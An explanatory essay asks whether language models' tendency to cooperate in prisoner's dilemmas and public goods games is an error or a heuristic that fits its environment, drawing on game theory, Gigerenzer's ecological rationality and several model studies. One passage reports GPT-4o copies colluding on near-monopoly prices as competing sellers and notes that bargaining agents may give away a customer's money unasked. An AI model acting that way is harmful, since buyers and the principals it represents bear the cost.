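# Cooperative defaults in AI agents: errors to correct or rules that fit their environment?

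## What would make a cooperative default a bug, and what would make it a good rule?

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do better if nobody does. For example, four households might share a well, and each would rather leave the upkeep to the other three. Game theorists call the selfish option defection and the considerate one cooperation. They have studied this choice since 1950, first with human volunteers and in recent years also with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

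Language models often cooperate more than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies of models in strategic games, includes one in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in 65% of single-round dilemmas, compared with 37% for people in earlier experiments. A cooperative default is a tendency to cooperate before, or without, working out the payoff of each option. It is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. An agent using explicit optimization instead models its options and their consequences, then takes the option with the highest calculated payoff. In a single-round dilemma that option is defection, so the default looks like a mistake. Whether it is one depends on what counts as rational behaviour, which scholars debated long before language models existed.

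### Two games

In the best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time and neither can bind the other to a promise. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives a common set of payoffs, in points. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
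| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection earns more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 1 + 4*p*, so defection leads by 1 + *p* points for any *p*, as long as a player's own choice does not change *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for this argument to work, players need to know only their own payoffs and don't have to assume that the other player is rational.

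Two players who follow this reasoning earn 1 point each, although both would earn 3 by cooperating. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and earn 5.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave to several models, each of four players either puts an endowment into a common pool or keeps it. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, contributors or not. Each point that a player contributes therefore becomes two points, and a quarter of those two, half a point, comes back to the giver. The other half-points go to the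 other three players. With an endowment of 100 points the sums look like this:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the endowment earns 50 points more than giving it in every row, so keeping is the dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, nobody gives and everyone ends up with 100 points, instead of the 200 each would have if all four gave.

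Both analyses assume a one-shot game, with no later round in which the players could reward or punish each other. In a repeated game, the same players face the same dilemma over many rounds. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an early experiment of this kind in 1950, in which two colleagues played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in succession. The pair sometimes cooperated, although in equilibrium both would defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, responded to a draft of the results by saying that the experiment did not show that defection would be irrational in a single round. Nash also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that might always continue. When both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in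 the round before, and so on back to the start, which economists call backward induction. When each round leaves some chance of another, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium if that chance, called the continuation probability, is high enough.

### Error or fit

On one view, cooperation in a one-shot game is a bug. The agent has miscalculated or is acting on a preference nobody asked it to have, and better reasoning should fix this. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) provide solid evidence for this view in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment. When moving first, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time and people 30%. The effect of changing the payoffs is more telling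 than this gap. Across six versions of the game, people's first-move cooperation ranged from 18% to 43% and tended to rise where cooperation paid better, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%.

Lu and colleagues also asked the model to predict its partner's behaviour, which helps us judge whether its cooperation was an error. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector got 90 and the other player 10. On average, GPT-4o predicted that 63% of partners would cooperate if it cooperated first, and 32% if it defected. Given those predictions, opening with cooperation would earn about 32 points and opening with defection 39, yet the model cooperated in 94% of sessions. In another version, mutual cooperation earned 75 points and mutual defection 30. With similar predictions, cooperation would earn about 55 points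 and defection 49. The model behaved almost the same way in both versions, though cooperating maximized its own expected score only in the second.

The second mover's choice is easier to interpret, because the partner has already chosen. In the version with the 45-point reward, a second mover who sees cooperation can take 90 points by defecting. GPT-4o settled for 45 in 90% of sessions, while only 15% of people did. Uncertainty about the partner can't explain that choice, but a preference could. Lu and colleagues fitted a standard economic model in which an agent may dislike earning less or more than its partner. They estimated that GPT-4o incurred a penalty of 0.61 points for every point by which it came out ahead, compared with 0.24 for people. A defector earns 80 points more than the partner, so with GPT-4o's penalty the 90 points are worth about 41, less than the 45 from cooperating.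 Under this model, what looked like bad arithmetic is the consistent pursuit of an unusual goal. Lu and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as GPT-4o's real inner preferences, and they suspect it follows a simpler fixed rule of the form "cooperate when possible".

The remedy depends on whether the agent miscalculates or dislikes coming out ahead. Reasoning could correct a miscalculation but would not remove the dislike, since an agent with that dislike could count the points perfectly and still cooperate. Lu and colleagues found almost no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models that reason before they answer. But OpenAI had also trained those models differently, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the reasoning itself made the difference.

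The rival view starts from the idea that a single game is too small a sample to judge a rule by. In his lecture *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2008) argued that people adopt rules that work well on the whole, rather than maximizing in each separate act. They pick up these rules by learning, copying or evolution, and then apply them even where they lose. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 German marks and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Students turned down offers of 20 marks from a stranger they would never deal with again. Refusing loses money in that one game, but it makes sense as part of a rule against letting people push you around, because outside the laboratory other people hear how you behaved.

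Aumann's example of the bees shows how a rule that usually works can fail. The entomologist Andreas Bertsch let young bees learn that blue artificial flowers held nectar and yellow ones did not, then swapped them. The bees kept visiting the empty blue flowers until they starved. Learning early which flowers hold nectar and sticking to them works well in a meadow, where flowers do not switch like this, but it killed the bees in Bertsch's laboratory. Aumann was describing how people behave, not recommending that they follow rules in this way. He said he would advise the student to take the 20 marks.

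A defence of the default must therefore go beyond explaining the rule and justify endorsing it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer does this by building on the work of Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who coined the term bounded rationality. *Invariants of Human Behavior* (Simon, 1990) compares rational behaviour to the cutting of a pair of scissors, with the task environment as one blade and the actor's computational abilities as the other. Neither blade explains the behaviour alone. *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) concludes that a strategy is rational or irrational only relative to a particular physical or social environment.

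Gigerenzer therefore contrasts two standards of rationality. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) uses "logical rationality" to cover consistency axioms, the maximization of expected utility, Nash equilibrium and backward induction. Ecological rationality is about how well a rule works in the world, so a heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where the agent uses it. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) keeps the logical standard but limits it to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. A lottery is a small world. Planning a picnic is not, because something unforeseen may happen, and neither is chess, because nobody can work through all the sequences of moves. In cases like these two, Gigerenzer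 argues, simple rules can serve an agent's goals better than an attempt at optimization.

This supports the cooperative default less than it may seem to. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma with stated payoffs is about as small as a world can get, and the case for defecting in it doesn't require probabilities. A defender of the default has to appeal instead to uncertainty about whether the agent is in that game. In real encounters, an agent rarely knows that its partner will never return and that nobody else will hear about what happened.

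With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, cooperating in a single round with a cooperative partner earns 3 points, 2 fewer than defecting. In a ten-round relationship with a partner who cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects, steady cooperation earns 30 points, while defecting from the start earns 5 + 9 = 14. That 16-point difference offsets eight single-round losses. An agent that could reliably tell the two situations apart would do better still by defecting in single rounds and cooperating in long relationships. So the cooperative default is a good rule only where long relationships are common enough and the cues that distinguish them from single meetings are unreliable or take a lot of effort to read.

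Language models respond to such cues to some extent. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that models, like people, cooperate more when future interaction is possible, but apply this rule more rigidly than people do and adjust less as the game changes. This weakly supports the idea of fit, because the models' cooperation depends on the situation, but only crudely.

### Three yardsticks

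Much of the disagreement about whether models behave rationally comes from scoring them on different things. Researchers can measure how much the agent earned, how much the whole group earned, or how closely the agent's choices matched equilibrium theory. In a single round of the public goods game, keeping the endowment scores best on the agent's earnings and on the match with theory, but contributing it scores best on the group's earnings, because every 100 points contributed adds 100 to the group's total.

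All three can differ when the game lasts several rounds. Suppose it lasts ten rounds, a number known in advance, and the agent has three partners who contribute until somebody fails to and then stop for good.

| The agent's plan | Agent's total | Group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in every round | 1,150 | 4,300 |
| Contribute nine times, keep in the last round | 2,050 | 7,900 |
| Contribute in every round | 2,000 | 8,000 |

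Backward induction leads to the top row, which is the worst of the three for everyone, including the agent. It fails because these partners do not reason backwards. An agent that wants the most points for itself should take the middle row, and one that cares about the group should take the bottom row. The selfish plan in the middle row earns only 50 points more than steady contribution in the bottom row if the agent times it correctly, and 50 points less if the agent stops giving one round too early.

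*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a wide range of tests, uses two different standards to score cooperation. Its game theory section counts defecting more often in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and keeping more tokens in a public goods game as more rational. Its collective rationality section includes a prisoner's dilemma without a fixed end and several coordination games, and scores efficiency, meaning how near the players came to the highest possible payoffs. Most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, did worse than people on the game theory tests, and almost all of them did better than people on cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to the games being too complex for most models. A habit of cooperating would produce the same pattern in the dilemmas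 even if the models understood them, though it would not explain why the models also did worse than people at guessing games, which involve no cooperation or defection. The two sections cover different games, so their scores do not strictly contradict each other, but a developer who trained a model to score higher on the one-shot dilemmas could easily lower its collective rationality scores.

Earnings can mislead in a similar way. Li and Shirado mixed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o in groups playing a repeated public goods game. Within each mixed group, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Whether o1 looks like the better player therefore depends on whether one compares players within a group or compares whole groups.

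An AI agent's gains and losses usually belong to someone else. Unlike a laboratory volunteer, who gives away their own money, an agent that cooperates by default while bargaining for a customer is generous with the customer's money, and the customer may not have agreed to that. Judging the default by its benefit to the group doesn't settle whether it is a good rule, because somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. Lu and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o set prices as two competing sellers. When the instructions hinted at collusion, prices climbed close to monopoly level, so the sellers' cooperation came at the buyers' expense. Lu and colleagues conclude that whoever deploys an agent should choose its goals beforehand. They trained one version of GPT-4o to maximize its own payoff and another to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

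### Where a model's default comes from

Aumann's bees evolved their rule in meadows where it worked. If a language model's default fits some environment, training must have produced that fit. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) notes that AI research has no single definition of a rational agent, and that language models can look irrational simply because researchers judge them by measures the models weren't trained on.

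Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on examples of good answers to requests. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Next, in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, often abbreviated RLVR, the model attempts mathematics problems or writes code, a program checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, though developers vary the order and repeat steps. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of that ability from reinforcement learning. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers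 with access to them can test at which stage a habit appears or fades.

A cooperative default could enter at several of these points. Human writing often describes people who will have to deal with each other again, so pretraining may pass on rules suited to lasting relationships. Preference training rewards answers that judges find helpful and considerate, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such general aims may explain GPT-4o's tendency to put others first in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Training on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers doesn't reward treating a partner well, because the problems don't involve one.

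## When can a simple rule beat explicit optimization?

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, dispute the assumption that a rule which ignores information saves effort but must be less accurate than a calculation which uses it. They call this assumption the accuracy-effort trade-off and argue that it often fails. Even when gathering information and computing take no effort, they write, there is typically a point beyond which more of either makes predictions worse. If that holds for dealings with other agents, a cooperative default could have advantages beyond saving effort.

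A simple rule can beat explicit optimization only when the agent lacks some knowledge. In one of Savage's small worlds with known probabilities, nothing beats a correct calculation, although a simple rule may reach the same answer with less work. In a large world, the agent has to estimate the probabilities from limited experience, or cannot foresee all the consequences. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, draw a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty, and argue that uncertainty calls for rules that are robust rather than optimal. A robust rule does reasonably well across many possible worlds, while an optimal one does best in the world its designer assumed. An agent that meets a new partner is usually in a large world, because it doesn't know how often this partner cooperates.

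### Bias, variance and noise

Statistics explains how ignoring information can improve a prediction. The usual measure of a prediction method is its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth. This error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples of data it might have seen. Variance measures how much the predictions vary from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method could predict.

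Suppose an agent must estimate how often a new partner cooperates. Across all partners, the true cooperation rate averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so most partners cooperate in 60% to 80% of rounds. The simplest method is to guess 0.7 for everybody and ignore what the partner does. This guess never changes, so it has no variance, and its error consists entirely of squared bias, which averages 0.1², or 0.01.

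The agent can instead watch its partner for *n* rounds and use the share in which the partner cooperated as its estimate. This estimate is unbiased, but it varies with the rounds the agent happens to see. For a partner with true rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Averaged over all partners, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.7 − 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.2, so the error is 0.2/*n*. This equals 0.01 when *n* is 20, so the agent does better by ignoring the partner's record until it has seen 20 rounds, and by using the record alone after that.

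A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, which is what it knows about partners in general, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. If the partners' cooperation rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the prior here is equivalent to having already seen 14 cooperative moves in 20 rounds. The agent adds the new rounds to that count. Its error is 0.2/(*n* + 20), which is lower than that of either simpler method at every sample size.

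| Rounds observed | Always guess 0.7 | Use the observed share | Combine both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0017 |

Predicting the partner's next move, rather than its long-run rate, adds unavoidable error because individual moves are noisy. Even an agent that knew the rate exactly would have an average squared error of 0.2. After 20 rounds, the total, including this noise, is 0.21 for each of the simple methods and 0.205 for the Bayesian method, so the extra sophistication helps very little in this task.

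A simple curve can also predict better than a flexible one when researchers fit curves to data. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a location whose temperature over the year followed a cubic curve, and fitted polynomials to 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve is too simple to reproduce the true pattern, but it predicted better than a polynomial of degree ten, which could have reproduced the pattern exactly. The more flexible curve had also fitted the noise in the readings, a problem known as overfitting.

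The bias-variance argument applies when the best choice depends on something uncertain, such as whether the partner will return a favour in a later round. It doesn't justify cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, because the agent has nothing to estimate.

### Take-the-best and equal division

The best-known evidence for simple rules comes from tasks that involve no partner at all. Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The agent has a set of yes-or-no cues, for example whether a city has a football team in the top league. Each cue has a validity, the share of correct answers among all the pairs in which the cue favours one side. The rule has three steps:

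1. Go through the cues from the most valid to the least valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

The agent never looks at the remaining cues and doesn't consider how much the cues overlap. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, uses all the cues and estimates a weight for each that accounts for the overlap. Tallying falls between the two and only counts the cues on each side.

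In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 datasets from fields including psychology, biology and economics. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best was the most accurate on the unseen half on average, followed by tallying and then regression. Take-the-best also used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. Before hearing the result, experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

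The comparison put regression at something of a disadvantage, because the researchers had turned many continuous measurements into yes-or-no cues by splitting them at the median, which discarded detail that regression could have used. The amount of data also matters. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, which covered 22 houses. The task was to say which of two houses had sold for more. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but regression predicted better after 100. Similarly, the fixed guess in the worked example lost its lead once the agent had seen enough data.

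Even with little data, a simple rule doesn't always beat a more complex one. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still performed worse than a more laborious version of the rule, because take-the-best had higher variance. In another environment, the simple version performed better.

Investment is a harder test because optimization there has a famous theory behind it. Harry Markowitz won the Nobel prize in economics for working out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of expected return and risk. The calculation needs each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how the returns move together. Equal division, often written 1/N, puts the same amount into each of the N assets and needs none of this information. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that Markowitz used equal division for his own retirement savings.

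DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. Each month, the models estimated their inputs from the previous ten years of monthly returns and chose a portfolio for the following month. The researchers scored each portfolio on its return relative to its risk (the Sharpe ratio), the riskless return an investor would accept in exchange for it, and how much trading it required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of the three measures.

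*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft, shows how a small input error can make optimization produce an absurd portfolio. Take two assets that both return 8% a year with 20% volatility and have almost perfectly correlated returns. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor misjudges the first asset's return as 9%, the formula puts 635% of the investor's wealth into it, financed by shorting the second asset for 535%. For parameters typical of US stocks, the basic Markowitz model would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

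DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark and did not recommend it as a strategy. Optimized portfolios have since often beaten it when analysts used better forecasts of volatility. The result is therefore evidence against optimization only when the inputs are poor. An agent in a social dilemma may well have poor inputs too, depending on how much it knows about its partners.

### One-shot games against strangers

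Unlike a house or a stock, a partner has interests of its own and may exploit a predictable rule. The philosopher Kim Sterelny therefore argued that rules of thumb would fail against intelligent competitors: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, tested this claim with computer simulations of one-shot games.

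They ran ten policies against each other. Three simple ones were choosing at random, going for the highest payoff on offer (maxmax) and choosing the action with the best worst case (maxmin). Level-1 assumes the opponent chooses at random and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Dominance-1 does the same after ruling out any action that would be plainly foolish for the opponent. Level-2 is the best reply to level-1, and level-3 is the best reply to level-2. "Social maximum" aims for the largest total payoff, and "equality" aims for the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. The tenth and most complex policy was to play a Nash equilibrium.

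The games had between 2 and 20 actions per player and randomly drawn payoffs. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied how far the players' interests agreed, from partly aligned through neutral to partly opposed. They also hid each payoff with a fixed probability, which ranged from zero to 80% in steps of five percentage points. The players filled the gaps with plausible values based on the payoffs they could see, then played the completed game, but they earned the true payoffs. Each of the 969 combinations of game size, hidden information and alignment had 25,000 games.

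The scores below are average payoffs in a world where a payoff drawn at random averages zero. The "average" columns assume the opponent could use any of the policies. In the "worst case" columns, the opponent uses whichever policy hurts the player most.

| Policy | Average: neutral | Average: aligned | Average: opposed | Worst case: neutral | Worst case: aligned | Worst case: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
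| Dominance-1 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 24.5 | −21.6 |
| Level-1 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | −23.5 |
| Social maximum | 20.4 | 44.8 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 10.7 | −9.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 18.7 | 43.1 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 9.4 | −8.7 |
| Maxmin | 16.5 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 3.8 |

Level-1 and dominance-1 clearly beat equilibrium play on average when interests were neutral or opposed. When interests were aligned, equilibrium play averaged higher than both, and social maximum scored higher still. In the worst case, level-1 and dominance-1 clearly beat equilibrium play when interests were neutral or aligned, but they did badly when interests were opposed, where the cautious maxmin rule did best.

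Hidden payoffs explain part of this. Level-1 averages over many payoffs, so one wrong guess rarely changes its choice, but it can change the equilibrium. In opposed games with just 20% of payoffs hidden, the equilibrium policy made its full-information choice less than 20% of the time.

However, the equilibrium player was handicapped because Spiliopoulos and Hertwig let it use only equilibria in which each player picks a definite action. It chose at random when a game had none, which happened in 93% of the largest opposed games. When they counted only games that had such an equilibrium, equilibrium play was among the best policies on the average measure, although a much simpler policy always matched it. Equilibrium play still did worse than level-1 and dominance-1 in the worst case. These results suggest that equilibrium reasoning gained little over simple rules and was more fragile.

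None of this is an argument for cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a level-1 player expects an average of 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects, as do the maxmax, maxmin, dominance-1, level-2, level-3 and equilibrium players. Of the ten policies, only social maximum reliably cooperates, because mutual cooperation has the largest total payoff. It is also the closest to the "cooperate when possible" rule that Lu and colleagues suspected in GPT-4o.

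Social maximum had the highest average score in games where the players' interests were aligned, but it was vulnerable, with a worst-case score of 10.7 in those games against 25.0 for level-1. It did very well against copies of itself, and Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect that it could spread through a whole population once enough players used it. The random games contain few real dilemmas. If the two players' payoffs are unrelated, only one two-action game in 144 is a prisoner's dilemma, so a policy's average across all these games tells us little about how it would do where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff.

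Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, also looked across many games, but asked which goals would survive evolution. They simulated players meeting in random games with two actions each. Some players cared about their own payoff, some about the sum of both payoffs, some about beating the other player, and some about minimizing regret, the gap between what they earned and what the best reply would have earned. Each player either treated the opponent's two actions as equally likely or assumed no odds and prepared for the worst. When every player prepared for the worst, regret minimizers were the only type that others could not displace. When both attitudes to uncertainty were present, the survivors were regret minimizers and players who maximized their expected payoff. Players who cared about the sum of both payoffs died out. So maximizing one's own payoff is not always the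 best design, even for earning payoffs. But a regret minimizer still defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection never leaves any regret.

### Should an agent ever ignore information?

In the worked example, the fixed guess beat the observed share in short samples, but the Bayesian beat both. Parpart and colleagues argue that, in general, a heuristic succeeds because it contains a roughly correct assumption about the world, and that an agent that combined the same assumption with all the data would do better.

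The proof starts from regression with an adjustable prior. The agent knows in advance whether each cue counts for or against, and the prior pulls every cue's weight towards zero. A very weak prior gives a result close to ordinary regression. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink and become more equal. In the limit, only the direction of each cue matters, and the method becomes tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses only the overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best in the same way. Heuristics and regression are therefore two ends of one scale. Likewise, the fixed guess of 0.7 is a prior with infinite weight, the observed share uses no prior, and the Bayesian gives its prior the weight of 20 rounds.

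Parpart and colleagues then ran their models on the same 20 datasets that had made take-the-best famous. A prior of medium strength gave the best predictions in all 20, whether the models trained on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when the direction of each cue was given in advance. This suggests that regression did worse in some earlier tests because it got the direction of a cue wrong in small samples.

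This is a strong objection to the claim that ignoring information is best in itself. But the guarantee behind it applies only to an agent with the right prior. Suppose that partners in a new environment cooperate half the time on average, with the same spread as before, while the Bayesian still expects 0.7. After 20 rounds, the plain observed share now does better than the Bayesian, with an error of 0.012 compared with 0.0155. The fixed guess does worst, at 0.05. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by comparing a range of strengths on test cases, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to choose one beforehand.

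An agent that expects cooperation by default but revises that expectation based on its partner's conduct will usually do better than one that cooperates regardless. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, is a crude version of this approach.

### When thinking has a cost

Another objection keeps optimization as the standard but changes what the agent optimizes. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this idea in 2020 under the name resource rationality. An agent should use the strategy with the greatest value once the cost of carrying it out has been subtracted:

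value of a strategy = expected payoff − cost of the time and computation it uses

A heuristic is then rational when finding a better answer takes more effort than the improvement is worth. After 20 rounds with a partner, the Bayesian has half the error of the fixed guess, but it had to record and process those rounds. If the deal is worth a few pennies, guessing 0.7 may be the better strategy. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a related standard from AI research called bounded optimality, under which an agent must do at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. They say this is often hard to achieve in practice.

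Resource rationality and the bias-variance argument both support simple rules, but they have different implications for an agent with plenty of computing power. If a rule only saves effort, such an agent should drop it and will lose nothing. If the rule keeps the agent from reading too much into a few observations, computing power won't replace it, because more computation doesn't produce more observations. A language model that reasons for another thousand words about a new partner has still seen the same number of rounds. The extra reasoning may help it combine its general knowledge with those rounds more sensibly, as the Bayesian does, but it may also lead the model to find patterns that aren't there.

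### How does an agent know which rule to use?

If every rule works in some environments and fails in others, an agent has to pick the right one. Critics can fairly ask whether this choice requires the full calculation that heuristics were supposed to avoid. An agent that calculates each rule's payoff in its current situation is optimizing, but if it picks a rule blindly, it has no reason to expect success.

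Gigerenzer and Brighton say that nobody fully understands how people select rules, but they identify three influences. Memory limits the choice, since someone who knows only one fact about two cities can't use a rule that weighs ten facts. Feedback strengthens rules that have worked before. People also adjust their choice to the structure of the task, though imperfectly. For example, people often assume that a Swiss city they have heard of is larger than one they haven't, which is right for 86% of pairs. Recognition is useless for judging which city is farther from the centre of Switzerland, where it is right 51% of the time. In an experiment by the psychologist Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition when judging population, and 54% did when judging distance.

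*Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) presents a model that learns how to make decisions in a given environment while limiting computation. The model arrives at familiar heuristics without having them built in. Given the ranking of cues by importance, it relies on a single cue, as take-the-best does. Given only the direction of each cue, it weights them equally. Given neither, it combines several cues with different weights. The information an agent has about its environment can therefore determine which rule suits it.

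Both answers are harder to apply to social dilemmas. Feedback works well when the consequences of a choice are quick and visible. An agent that defects on a stranger sees the 5 points at once, but it may never learn about the deals it lost because the stranger told others. Learning from such feedback would favour defection even where cooperation does better in the long run.

Small mistakes about the environment can also make a good rule a bad one. In the worked example, always guessing 0.7 was better than watching the partner for up to 20 rounds because partners were fairly similar. If the average stays at 0.7 but the standard deviation is 0.3, the fixed guess has an error of 0.09, and observing a partner for two rounds is better. An agent must know how varied its partners are to choose between the methods, and it can only learn this by dealing with many of them.

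One way round the problem is to learn a prior from a realistic collection of tasks. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, used a language model to create such a collection. They prompted it to generate everyday prediction problems, such as estimating a person's weight from the calories they eat, and then the data for each problem. They collected about 10,000 problems that involved learning the relationship between two quantities. Roughly 75% of the relationships were straight lines, mostly rising ones, and the rest were mainly exponential, quadratic or periodic. The researchers found similar statistical patterns in real datasets.

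They then trained a neural network on these problems until it could learn a new one from a few examples. They gave it no heuristics or prior assumptions, so its assumptions came from the tasks. Jagadish and colleagues compared the network with people in 15 experiments on learning relationships, sorting things into categories and making decisions. It predicted people's individual answers better than several established psychological models. In one experiment, participants drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. Where the curve continued beyond the points, the network predicted the drawings with an average squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network that had learned from a hand-designed prior.

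These results make it plausible that a language model learns much of the structure of everyday problems from text, as a well-fitted default would require. They don't show that its cooperative default is well fitted. The language model only generated the problems, and a separate network solved them. Matching people's answers also doesn't guarantee good performance, because people may make the same mistakes. Straight lines and food categories, unlike partners, don't respond to how an agent treats them. To test the same idea on cooperation, researchers would need to compare the partners a model predicts with the partners it actually encounters.

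## Which rules do well in repeated dilemmas?

In a repeated dilemma, players can respond to how their partner behaved in earlier rounds, which they can't do if they choose at the same time and never meet again. This can make cooperation the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own points, if another round is likely enough and the partner follows the right kind of rule.

### How likely must the next round be?

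Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round the match continues with probability δ. The match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two when δ is 1/2 and ten when δ is 0.9.

Consider first a partner who uses permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. This partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner expects 3/(1 − δ) points. An agent that defects gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

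3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, answering one defection with one defection. An agent facing it can defect once, cooperate while being punished, and then return to mutual cooperation. The agent gains 2 points when it defects (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. Steady cooperation scores at least as well only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore deters a selfish partner only if the relationship lasts at least three rounds on average, rather than two.

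Both thresholds are for an agent that knows its partner's rule, but agents usually don't. Suppose some partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Compared with an agent that always defects, one that plays tit-for-tat loses 1 point with each defector, because it cooperates in the first round. It gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) points with each tit-for-tat partner. The table shows what share of partners must play tit-for-tat for the gains to cover the losses.

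| Continuation probability | Average rounds | Gain per tit-for-tat partner | Share of tit-for-tat partners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 3/4 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 6% |

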